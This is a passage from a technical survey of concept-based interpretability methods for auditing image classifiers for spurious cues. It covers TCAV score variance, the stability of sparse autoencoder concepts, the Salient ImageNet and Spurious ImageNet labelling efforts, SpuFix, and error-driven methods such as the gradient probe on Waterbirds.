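Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.02 for every image, which could happen at the penultimate layer, and the estimate from 100 pictures has a standard deviation of 0.1. One set of pictures might give S = 0.03 and the next S = −0.02. The TCAV score then drops from 1 to 0. α-TCAV with κ = 1 drops from Φ(0.3) = 0.62 to Φ(−0.2) = 0.42. With κ = ½, which matches Multi-TCAV with five batches, it drops from 0.56 to 0.46.

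The formulas of Schnoor and colleagues give the average and standard deviation of each score over many sets of pictures.

| Score | Average, 100 pictures | Standard deviation, 100 pictures | Average, 400 pictures | Standard deviation, 400 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Multi-TCAV, five batches | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
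| α-TCAV, κ = ½ | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Both versions of α-TCAV vary much less than ordinary TCAV. Using four times as many pictures halves the standard deviation of the sensitivity but hardly changes the standard deviation of any score. Dividing by τ_i magnifies the sensitivity as fast as the extra pictures reduce its noise. If the concept were exactly neutral, the score with κ = 1 would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many pictures the auditor used.

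For a single image, the score with κ = 1 equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided test for a positive sensitivity. It measures how confident the auditor can be about the sign of the sensitivity, not how strongly the concept affects the class. With enough pictures, true sensitivities of 0.02 and 2 would both score close to 1.

### The experiment on bird attributes

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on a standard dataset of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They used a frozen ResNet-18 with a small non-linear classifier on top, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They scored ten attributes for each of ten bird classes, learning the CAVs from 40, 160 or 400 pictures. For each setting, they drew 250 sets of pictures and computed every score from the same sets, using five batches for Multi-TCAV.

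Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable, and α-TCAV with κ = ½ was the least. The gradual vote hardly changed the order of the concepts. Rank correlations were close to 1 between α-TCAV with κ = 1 and ordinary TCAV, and between α-TCAV with κ = ½ and Multi-TCAV. But these correlations are between different methods, not repeated runs of one method, so they don't show that an auditor with new pictures would get the same ranking.

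To check whether the scores were right, Schnoor and colleagues also computed a reference direction for each attribute in two ways. The pooled direction was the difference between all the birds with the attribute and all those without it. Since an attribute is more common in some species than in others, this direction may partly represent species. The balanced direction avoids much of this by taking the difference within each species and then averaging over species.

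The share of a class's images with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two directions. For some of the smoothed scores, the error relative to the balanced direction even rose slightly as the number of pictures increased. Schnoor and colleagues attribute this to the CAVs converging on the pooled direction, which adding pictures does not correct.

### Rerunning an extraction method

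An auditor who uses extracted concepts has to match them across runs before comparing their ranks. The usual method pairs them one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. In an example from Fel, Lubana and colleagues, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run of a sparse autoencoder had no real counterpart in another run, where its match had a similarity of only 0.58. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data made the concepts about as unstable as changing the random seed.

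A rerun is a proper test of stability only if it starts from different initial values. The stabilised autoencoder of Fel, Lubana and colleagues builds its concepts from cluster centres of the activations. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run started from the same centres, so the concept vectors were identical before training began. They repeated the comparison on a small scale with DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, and measured the average cosine distance between matched concepts, where 0 means identical directions.

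| Autoencoder | Starting point | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Different random vectors | 0.43 |
| Stabilised | Same cluster centres | 0.24 |
| Ordinary | Same cluster centres | 0.07 |

An ordinary autoencoder was therefore more stable than the stabilised one when it had the same starting point. Brzozowski and Chung also gave the stabilised autoencoder different random starts on a language model, and its runs ended about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary kind. The vision test covered only one class and one group of settings, but given these results, the similarity of 0.93 that Fel, Lubana and colleagues reported is weak evidence that independent runs would find the same concepts.

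Cosine similarity can also make concepts look more alike than they are. If the activations lie far from zero, the concept vectors may all point roughly towards the mean activation. The average similarity between DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.30, and it fell to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. An auditor should also subtract the mean before extracting and matching concepts.

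*Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) describes a different remedy. It solves for the coefficients separately for each activation instead of computing them with a fixed linear encoder. This made the concepts and their coefficients more consistent across runs in several vision and language models.

A concept with a recognisable meaning may not reappear with a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders in language models learn many features that recur across seeds and others that do not. Even features that did not recur could have plausible explanations.

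### A practical check

The auditor can repeat the whole ranking, say, 100 times, redrawing the concept pictures, counterexamples and class images each time. If there are only 50 concept pictures, the auditor can draw 50 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. For extracted concepts, each repeat should extract the concepts again from a new random start, though the auditor may have to run fewer repeats if extraction is slow.

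The results for four concepts might look like this invented example, with mean contributions as the scores.

| Concept | Average score | Range of the middle 90% of runs | Usual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.4 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1 |
| Bill | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.0 | 2 or 3 |
| Reeds | 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 2 or 3 |
| Sky | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 4 |

Water is clearly first and sky clearly last. For the bill and the reeds, the auditor should look at the difference between their scores in each run, because scores from the same images may rise and fall together. If the difference ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, the auditor should report the two concepts as tied and inspect both. A rank correlation for the whole list is less informative, since it can be high even if the top two concepts often swap places.

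If the ranking varies too much, the auditor can redraw one input at a time to find the cause. Adding random counterexamples is easy, but adding concept pictures or class images usually means collecting and labelling them. A high-ranking concept that appears in only some extraction runs may be an accident of the method or a rare cue, such as the source tag on the horse photographs. The auditor can test a suspected cue without extracting it again by collecting pictures of it and learning a CAV from them.

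## Telling spurious concepts from legitimate ones by inspection

A high class-level score shows only that the network uses a concept, so a bill and a lake can both score high for "waterbird". Someone still has to decide which of the top-ranked concepts belong to the class. The largest attempts to do this have used ImageNet, which has no ready-made list of suspicious cues.

### Asking people about single neurons

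Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, treated each neuron of the penultimate layer as a concept. The concept vector for neuron j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and its coefficient is the activation entry a_j. They ranked the neurons for class y by

importance of neuron j = w_yj × (mean of a_j over the images predicted as y)

This is entry j of the class mean of w_y ⊙ a, where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Since w_y is the gradient of the logit at this layer, the formula averages gradient times activation over the class. The ranking is therefore by mean contribution.

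The network was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes a network resist small image changes designed to fool it. Neurons in such a network often respond to things that people can recognise. Altering an image to activate one of these neurons also produces a visible change, whereas with an ordinary network the change would look something like noise.

Singla and Feizi took the five highest-ranked neurons for each of 232 classes, and five online workers judged each of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs. The workers saw a definition of the class with three example photographs. For the neuron, they saw the five images that activated it most, a heat map for each, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The altered versions helped when a heat map was ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded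 to the wires.

The workers then said whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three of the five workers chose a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class. Of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs, 160 were spurious, and these covered 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

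Spurious neurons appeared at every rank from one to five, and more often at ranks four and five. A concept's rank therefore helps little in deciding whether it is spurious, and an auditor who checks only the top five concepts probably misses some spurious ones.

To check whether ordinary networks use the same cues, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the neurons picked out. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. That comparison rather favours their case because it can compare the most important spurious region with the least important core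 one, but the drake result holds whichever regions are compared.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 630 were labelled spurious, across 357 classes. One neuron, which apparently responds to mountains, was labelled spurious for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski" but core for "valley" and "volcano". An auditor therefore has to judge each concept separately for each class.

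Singla and colleagues also describe a spurious cue that is worth keeping. The flame of a burning match can be so bright that it hides the matchstick, and the flame is then good evidence that a matchstick is there.

The procedure can only find cues that a heat map or an altered image can show. Singla and Feizi warn that it may fail for cues without a clear location, such as a person's gender.

### Finding subgroups with neural PCA

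A class mean favours cues that appear in most of the images. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked at how the images of a class differ from its mean, using a method they call class-wise neural PCA. They start from the same products as Singla and Feizi:

ψ_y(x) = w_y ⊙ a

The entries of ψ_y(x) add up to the logit, apart from the constant b_y. The next step is to subtract the class mean ψ̄_y, computed over the training images labelled y, and apply PCA to the differences. The components v_1, v_2, … are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

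C = Σ (ψ_y(x) − ψ̄_y)(ψ_y(x) − ψ̄_y)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the images of the class. Because PCA components are perpendicular and have length 1, any image's difference from the mean is the sum

ψ_y(x) − ψ̄_y = Σ_k [(ψ_y(x) − ψ̄_y) · v_k] v_k

Adding up the entries on both sides turns this into a statement about the logit. If **1** is a vector of ones, then **1** · v_k is the sum of the entries of v_k, and component k contributes

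α_k(x) = (**1** · v_k) × [(ψ_y(x) − ψ̄_y) · v_k]

h_y(a) = Σ_k α_k(x) + **1** · ψ̄_y + b_y

The last two terms add up to the average logit of the class, so α_k(x) is how far component k moves this image's logit above or below that average. A component whose entries sum to zero has no effect on the logit, however much it varies.

Over the training images of the class, ψ_y(x) − ψ̄_y and every α_k average to zero by construction, so ranking the components by mean contribution would leave them all tied. A large α_k identifies a subgroup of images in which the component raises the logit more than usual.

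Suppose the bill adds 1 to the "hummingbird" logit in every image, and a bird feeder adds 2 in 15% of images and 0 in the rest. Their mean contributions are 1 and 0.3, so the bill ranks well above the feeder by class mean. Centring subtracts these means, so the bill then contributes 0 in every image. If the feeder has its own component, its α is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 in images with a feeder and −0.3 in the others, so sorting the images by α puts all the images with feeders at the top.

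Centring has the opposite effect on a cue that nearly every image contains, so the class mean is better for finding such a cue. In the earlier example, water contributes 3 to most waterbird images and 2.85 on average, so its α is only 0.15 in the images with water and −2.85 in those without. An auditor who looked at the images with the highest α would see waterbirds on water and might not notice anything unusual.

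### Labelling all of ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and altered it, within a fixed limit, to maximize α_k. If the result shows a feeder without a bird and the network still labels it "hummingbird", the feeder alone can probably trigger the class.

They made such images for the 128 components with the most variation in each class, and kept the ten whose images gave the class the highest probability. A machine learning researcher then looked at each of the ten, along with the five training images with the highest α and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

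- the synthesised image mainly showed something other than the class object;
- the five training images consistently contained that thing;
- the heat maps were mostly off the class object.

The inspection took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and yielded 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed any they disagreed with, leaving 322 components in 233 classes.

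The second component for "hummingbird" was the bird feeder. Other spurious components were graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus and other plants for "koala", and a jet of water for "fireboat". Feeders, graffiti and plants lead the classifier to assign a class to images that do not belong to it. The water jet also leads it to confuse two ImageNet classes, because fountains have water jets too. Jets are more common in the training images of fireboats than in those of fountains, and the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats, which makes the jet detrimental on fountain images as well as spurious.

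### The Spurious ImageNet test

To measure how much other networks depend on these cues, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. It covers 100 of the spurious components, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per component. They searched a large public collection for images with a high α, and two people confirmed that each photograph contained the cue but not the class object.

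The score for a class is the probability that the network gives a random ImageNet test image of the class a higher class probability than a random photograph with only the cue. (This is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC.) A network that ignores the cue should score 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the class probabilities don't separate the two sets. The adversarially trained network averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes. It scored only 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually gave a higher flagpole probability to a photograph of a flag without a pole than to one of an actual flagpole.

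Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.748 and 0.882. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes raised one vision transformer's score from 0.850 to 0.917. A likely reason is that the larger dataset has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders.

A network can score high and still make many errors, because the score compares probabilities and does not count wrong labels. One pretrained network scored 0.93 on "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. However, the dataset includes only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks had already mistaken for the class, so it is useful for comparing networks but does not show how often handwriting in general is mistaken for a quill.

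### SpuFix

Because the logit is a sum of the α_k and a constant, Neuhaus and colleagues could correct it without retraining the network. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components S_y:

corrected logit = h_y(a) − Σ_{k in S_y} max(α_k(x), 0)

SpuFix removes only the part of a cue's contribution that exceeds the class average, so it is much better suited to cues that appear in a minority of images. In the invented feeder example, the feeder contributes 2 to the logit, and SpuFix subtracts 1.7 from the logit of every image with a feeder, leaving 0.3. In the water example, it would subtract only 0.15 of 3.

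Applying SpuFix to another network requires finding the same cue in that network's activations. Neuhaus and colleagues do this without new labels. They run the class's training images through both networks and look for the direction in the second network's weighted activations that varies most closely with α_k from the first.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after |
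|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G | Other large datasets, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The gain is large for the network in which the researchers found the components and smaller for the others. Accuracy drops slightly, and some of the drop may not be a real loss. In test images of "puck" and "balance beam", cropping often removes the object, and a network can then get the label right only by using the surroundings.

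The evaluation is partly circular, since α was used both to build SpuFix and to choose the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore gathered 30 more photographs of feeders, canals with buildings, and US flags, without using any network to select them. The adversarially trained network mistook 21 of them for hummingbirds, gondolas or flagpoles, and SpuFix reduced this to 7. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the correction also works on images that were not chosen using α. Other methods suppress a concept by editing the activations or the weights instead of the logit.

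### Why the counts differ

Singla and colleagues examined five candidate features per class and found 630 spurious ones in 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues, using neural PCA, examined ten per class and found 322 in 233 classes. About 13% of the candidates were spurious in the first study, compared with 3% in the second.

Much of the difference comes from the criteria. Singla and colleagues labelled a neuron spurious if three of five workers placed its focus off the object. Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only cues that could trigger the class on their own, so they also required the cue to appear in an image synthesised from plain grey. Both of their labellers had to agree.

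The larger count also includes duplicates. For the class "groom", four of the top five neurons responded to nearly the same images. The workers labelled three of these neurons spurious and one core, mostly by votes of three to two. PCA components are perpendicular and overlap less than neurons do. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's network, three of the top five components for "groom" were different spurious cues: the bride, the ceiling lights, and trees or bushes.

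The smaller list includes classes that are missing from the larger one. Of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, 46 had no spurious neuron in the earlier study. "Hummingbird" was one of them, because its top five neurons all picked out similar images, none of which showed the feeder. Neural PCA found the feeder in the same network. Neither count is a good estimate of how many spurious cues ImageNet classifiers use.

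### Letting a model judge the concepts

Thirteen hours is not much for 1,000 classes, but people have to repeat the work for each new dataset. If the concepts already have names, a language model can do the labelling. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) used GPT-3.5 instead of people to judge concepts for Waterbirds and for a dataset of cats and dogs. The prompt defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may accompany the label because of bias in the dataset.

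Using a language model to judge concepts by their names assumes that the names are right. The model would classify a "hooked bill" vector as legitimate even if the vector partly represented water, whereas a person looking at the images might notice the water.

SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, relies on images as well as words. For each neuron, it collects the images that excite the neuron most and crops them to the relevant part. It passes the crops through CLIP and averages the results, which gives a vector m_k for the neuron's meaning. The auditor writes one list of valid concepts for a class and another of spurious ones, and CLIP turns each description into a vector c. The neuron's match with a list is

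match = max over c in the list of [cos(m_k, c) − cos(m_k, c₀)]

where cos is the cosine similarity and c₀ is the vector for an empty description. A positive match means that some description on the list fits the neuron better than no description at all. SemanticLens also measures how relevant each neuron is to the class, so the auditor can concentrate on relevant neurons that match the spurious list or neither list.

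For the class "ox" in a ResNet-50, the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm trees, carts and Indian people. Each of these three spurious concepts matched relevant neurons. But the auditor has to think of a concept before listing it. Dreyer and colleagues had discovered the palm trees and the people by looking at neurons that matched none of their earlier descriptions. The lists reduce the amount of manual inspection, but the most surprising cues are the most likely to still require it.

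Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 more ImageNet classes, and every class had at least one relevant neuron that did not match a valid concept. For example, snow was relevant to "shovel" and a child to "screwdriver". However, a concept that matches a spurious description may do little harm. The "ox" logit separated pictures of oxen from generated pictures of only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person with an AUC above 0.98 for each. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of the pictures.

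SemanticLens works best when each neuron has one meaning. In an older network, VGG-16, many neurons responded to several unrelated things, and these tended to match neither list well. The method also depends on what CLIP can recognise, and for a skin cancer classifier the researchers used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They flagged 40 of the classifier's 512 neurons for cues such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. After they removed these neurons, adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20 points, so the flagged neurons evidently did not account for all of the network's use of colour.

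### Comparing class weights with words

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, search for spurious concepts in the classifier's weights. Their method, BEE (earlier called WASP), trains a linear layer on top of CLIP. Each class's weight vector starts as CLIP's vector for the class name, such as "fire truck". Training moves it towards whatever helps predict the label, which may include firefighters as well as trucks. The final weights w_y are still in CLIP's space, so BEE can compare them with CLIP's vector for any word.

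To get candidate concepts, BEE writes captions for the training images and extracts phrases from them. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove everything related to the classes themselves. BEE ranks the remaining concepts for class y by

score = w_y · c − min over classes y′ of (w_y′ · c)

where c is CLIP's vector for the concept. Since w_y · c is the logit's sensitivity to the concept, up to a constant factor, the score is how much more sensitive the class logit is to the concept than the least sensitive logit. To decide how many concepts to flag, BEE plots the sorted scores and cuts the list where the curve falls furthest below a straight line between its ends.

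The change in the weights during training motivates the method, but the score uses only the final weights. If CLIP already placed "firemen" close to "fire truck" before training, the score includes that association too. An auditor could use the difference between the final and initial weights to find what the new dataset added.

For Waterbirds, BEE listed forest, bamboo and grass for landbirds, and water, lake and boat for waterbirds. For ImageNet, it linked firemen to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested the firemen link with 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it labelled 93.4% as fire trucks. In two similar tests with dogs, it assigned about 37% of the pictures to the class that BEE had linked to the added concept. A standard ResNet-50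 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl next to firemen, and one trained with a more recent recipe recognised 80.1%, so the severity of the weakness varies between networks.

BEE needs no misclassified images, unlike methods that look for concepts among a network's errors. Păduraru and colleagues removed all landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background never contradicted the label. They then retrained the linear layer with a penalty for treating the flagged concepts differently in the two classes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. Using random concepts that passed the same filter raised it only to 46.6%, which is good evidence that the ranking found concepts that mattered.

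The method treats any concept unrelated to the class names as a potential spurious cue, so its results depend on the filter that removes related concepts. If the filter misses a core concept, the method could label it spurious. From the phrase "yellow and black bird standing", one language model kept only "standing", while another also kept "yellow and black", although plumage is a legitimate way to recognise a bird. BEE also cannot flag a cue that the captions omit, such as a small source tag, or one that CLIP does not represent, such as a faint pattern in the pixels. Because the score does not account for how often a concept occurs, a cue that affects very few images could rank high.

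### High weight and low co-occurrence

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng use rarity as the sign of a spurious concept. They reason that a network should rely on things that are usually present with the object, so if it relies heavily on something that is seldom there, the connection is probably spurious.

They extract concepts from every layer of a vision transformer with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the computations of the layers instead of a single activation. Each concept has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and decoder vectors, which give its effect on later layers. The weight from concept s to a later concept t is

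W_st = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers between s and t) · (encoder vector of t)

This weight is the same for every image. For a class such as "hummingbird", Chen and colleagues choose a concept t that strongly influences the class logit. They measure how often each of the other concepts is active together with t in images of the class, and sort the concepts as follows.

| Weight to the class concept | Active together with it | Label |
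|---|---|---|
| High | Often | Causal |
| High | Rarely | Spurious |
| Low | Often | Not discriminative |

The rule flagged the bird feeder as spurious for "hummingbird" and graffiti as spurious for "freight car" in a transformer trained on ImageNet. This is encouraging because Neuhaus and colleagues had found both cues in convolutional networks using a different method. But Chen and colleagues show only these two classes, and they do not report how often the rule flags a legitimate concept.

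A legitimate concept can be rare. A peacock's fanned tail is part of the bird and excellent evidence for the class, but many photographs show the tail folded, so the rule could flag the fanned tail as spurious. The rule could also miss the water in Waterbirds, which accompanies nearly all the waterbirds in training and would look causal. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by measuring co-occurrence on images from three datasets, which helps only if the other datasets do not share the bias.

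Another difficulty is that two concepts that are almost never active together can have a large weight between them by accident, as Chen and colleagues point out. They correct for this by multiplying the weight by the share of images in which both concepts are active. The corrected weights were a better guide to importance. Neutralising the ten concepts with the highest corrected weights lowered the accuracy of a CLIP network from 60% to 22%, while using the uncorrected weights to choose the ten lowered it to 48%.

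However, the correction makes rare cues harder to find. A concept that is active together with t in 1% of images needs an original weight 50 times as large as one that is active with t in 50% of images to get the same corrected weight. Without the correction, a rare concept may have a high weight by accident and no effect on any real image. An auditor would have to look at images in which both t and the rare concept are active to check whether it has an effect.

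## Using misclassified images to find misleading concepts

When a network correctly labels a gull over the sea as a waterbird, the bird and the background both favour that label, so the result does not show which of them the network needed. An error is more informative because the cues usually favour different labels. If the network labels a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird, the forest probably outweighed the gull. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. The explanation generated for the error was "wetland habitat", and most of the heron photographs in the training set show wetlands.

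This reasoning assumes that the network could have recognised the bird without the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained on no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Most of the misclassified birds were therefore recognisable, and the background had misled the network.

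Researchers first used errors to select images rather than concepts. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a network in the usual way, then trains a second network with more weight on the training images that the first one misclassified. The second network relies less on the spurious cue, but the method doesn't identify the cue.

### Accuracy by leading concept

A simple way to connect errors to concepts is to group images by their highest-scoring concept and compute the accuracy in each group, which Fel and colleagues call reliability. In their lemon example, peel texture scored highest in 90% of the images. The other three concepts shared the remaining 10%, so the 40% reliability of "a pile of round, yellow objects" may be based on few images. They also looked at images that the network had wrongly labelled as lemons, including one of a cathedral roof whose highest-scoring concept was the wedge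 shape of a cut lemon.

Reliability can point to the wrong concept. For example, suppose that in an audit set, water has the highest score for "waterbird" in every image that contains water, and the bill has the highest score in all other images.

| Group | Images | Predicted "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 100 | 95 |
| Waterbird on land | 100 | 50 |
| Landbird on water | 100 | 30 |
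| Landbird on land | 100 | 1 |

Among the images labelled "waterbird", water has a reliability of 95% and the bill only 50%, but the errors behind the bill's low figure happen because the water is missing, not because the bill is misleading. Among the images predicted to be waterbirds, 95 of the 125 with water are correct (76%), compared with 50 of the 51 without it (98%), so water is the less reliable concept in this group. An auditor should therefore compute reliability for both the labelled and the predicted images. The low reliability of the yellow pile could likewise mean that the pile misleads the network, or only that it is weak evidence when the peel isn't clearly visible.

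### Finding the change that corrects an error

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, look for the change in concepts that would correct a particular error. They begin with a library of 170 concepts, such as snow, stripes and blurriness, and learn a CAV for each. For a misclassified image with activation a and correct label y, they then choose amounts t_k that minimize

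L(h(a + t_1v_1 + … + t_Kv_K), y) + a penalty on the size of the amounts

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the network gives the correct class a probability of p. The penalty keeps most of the amounts at or near zero, so the explanation is short. A large positive t_k means adding concept k would help correct the error, and a large negative t_k means removing it would help.

The amounts also have to be realistic, so the method can't add a concept that the image already contains, remove one that it lacks, or add more of a concept than the example images contained. In one test, a network had learned "dog" from pictures of dogs with either water or a bed. Without these limits, the method attributed the network's error on an image of a dog in water partly to a lack of water.

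Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of animal with one planted cue, such as snow in every training image of a dog. For each network, they used up to 50 misclassified images that showed the animal without its cue. The planted cue was among the three highest-scoring concepts for 95% of these images, compared with 4% for control networks trained without a planted cue and 2% when concepts were picked at random. The sensitivity score of Kim and colleagues found the cue in only 0.3% of cases, though it was designed for whole classes, not single images.

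This is strong evidence that errors can identify a cue, but the setting was favourable because the cue appeared in every training image of the animal and the library contained a concept for it. When the researchers removed that concept, the method returned related concepts, which could still serve as a hint.

A concept can explain an error without being one that the network uses to recognise the class. Abid and colleagues also examined a classifier of skin conditions, which misdiagnosed 24 images of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin. For 23 of them, "dark skin" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the diagnosis. The training set had 259 images of this condition on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin, so the likely cause is a shortage of dark-skin examples.

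### The gradient probe

Vitry and colleagues (May 2026) combine this idea with extracted concepts, so the auditor does not need a concept library. They also replace the search for the best correction with a single gradient step. For a class y, the method works as follows.

1. Collect the audit images that the network predicts as y, cut them into patches, and extract concepts from the patches' activations with NMF, the non-negative factorisation that CRAFT uses.
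2. Collect the errors. False negatives are images of class y that the network labelled as something else, and false positives are images of another class that it labelled y.
3. For each error, compute the activation a and take one step that lowers the loss for the correct label: a′ = a − d∇ₐL. Replace any negative entries of a′ with zero.
4. Find the non-negative concept coefficients that best reconstruct a, and do the same for a′. A concept is "on" if its coefficient is above zero.
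5. Compare which concepts are on before and after the step.

The last comparison gives two net rates for each concept:

E_FN = (times switched on − times switched off) / (number of false negatives)

E_FP = (times switched off − times switched on) / (number of false positives)

The bias score is their average, S = ½(E_FN + E_FP), which can range from −1 to 1.

A false negative is still an image of the class, so it probably has the core features but lacks the spurious cue. A step that corrects it should therefore add the cue. A false positive probably has the cue without the core features, so a step that corrects it should remove the cue.

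Suppose a Waterbirds audit finds ten false negatives and eight false positives for the class "waterbird".

| Concept | Change on 10 false negatives | E_FN | Change on 8 false positives | E_FP | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Switched on in 7 | 0.70 | Switched off in 6 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| Bird shape | Switched on in 1 | 0.10 | None | 0 | 0.05 |

Vitry and colleagues flag a concept if its score is above 0.55, so they would flag water and leave the bird shape alone.

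### What the score measures

The gradient has a simple form when there are two classes and the logits are linear in the activation, as they are at the penultimate layer. If p is the probability of the correct class, then

∇ₐL = −(1 − p)(w_correct − w_other)

a′ = a + d(1 − p)(w_correct − w_other)

Let δ be the weight vector for "waterbird" minus the one for "landbird". Before the negative entries become zero, every false negative for "waterbird" moves along +δ and every false positive along −δ. Images with the same kind of error therefore differ only in their starting activation and the length of their step. The longest step is at most twice as long as the shortest, because a misclassified image has p below 0.5, which puts 1 − p between 0.5 and 1.

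Vitry and colleagues use a step size of d = 20,000, which is probably large enough for the step to swamp the starting activation. If so, a′ is nearly the same for every false negative, apart from its length, which doesn't affect which concepts are on. The same applies to the false positives. The gradient then determines only whether moving towards the class switches a concept on and moving away switches it off. For a concept that behaves in this way, the score becomes

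S = ½ + ½(f_FP − f_FN)

where f_FP and f_FN are the shares of false positives and false negatives in which the concept was on before the step. In the example, water was on in 75% of the false positives and 30% of the false negatives, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725. The bird shape was on in none of the false positives and 90% of the false negatives, which gives 0.05.

In this limit, the score mostly compares how often a concept appears in the two kinds of error. Vitry and colleagues found that the score's reliability rose with the step size and then levelled off, as one would expect if the step eventually outweighs the starting point. They used the gradient because a concept's presence is a noisy signal, but ranking the class-favouring concepts by f_FP − f_FN alone would be a useful comparison. It would need only the sign of each concept's effect on the margin, with no gradient step.

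Under this formula, a legitimate concept can also get a high score. Suppose most of the false positives are kingfishers, which have long bills but count as landbirds in Waterbirds, and most of the false negatives are short-billed auklets. The method would flag a "long bill" concept, because it would be common in the false positives and rare in the false negatives. The concept is detrimental on this audit set because it causes errors, but a long bill is still reasonable evidence for a waterbird.

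With more than two classes, the step raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, so its direction varies with the probabilities the network gives the wrong classes.

### Results on Waterbirds

Vitry and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds with different random seeds. The method flagged about four concepts per network. For concepts that scored above 0.55, an average of more than 80% of the pixels in the most strongly activating patches were background.

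To name the concepts, the researchers ran each concept's patches through an open-vocabulary image classifier. The usual landbird concept got names such as "bamboo", and the usual waterbird concept got "wave" and "sea". Another concept, found in about half the runs, responded to autumn leaves and occasionally to a wing with leaf-like camouflage. One found in about a fifth of the runs responded to coasts, but often also to the edge between a bird and the sea. Removing either of these last two concepts could also remove some information about the bird.

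The researchers then suppressed the flagged concepts. They merged the concepts of both classes into one collection, subtracted the flagged ones (the set B) from the activation of each test image, and stretched the result back to its original length:

a_sup = a − Σ_{k in B} u_kv_k

a_new = a_sup × ‖a‖ / ‖a_sup‖

As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset | Treatment | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
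|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 82.1% | 45.9 ± 1.5% |
| Waterbirds | Flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8 ± 4.0% |
| Waterbirds | Random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7 ± 8.5% |
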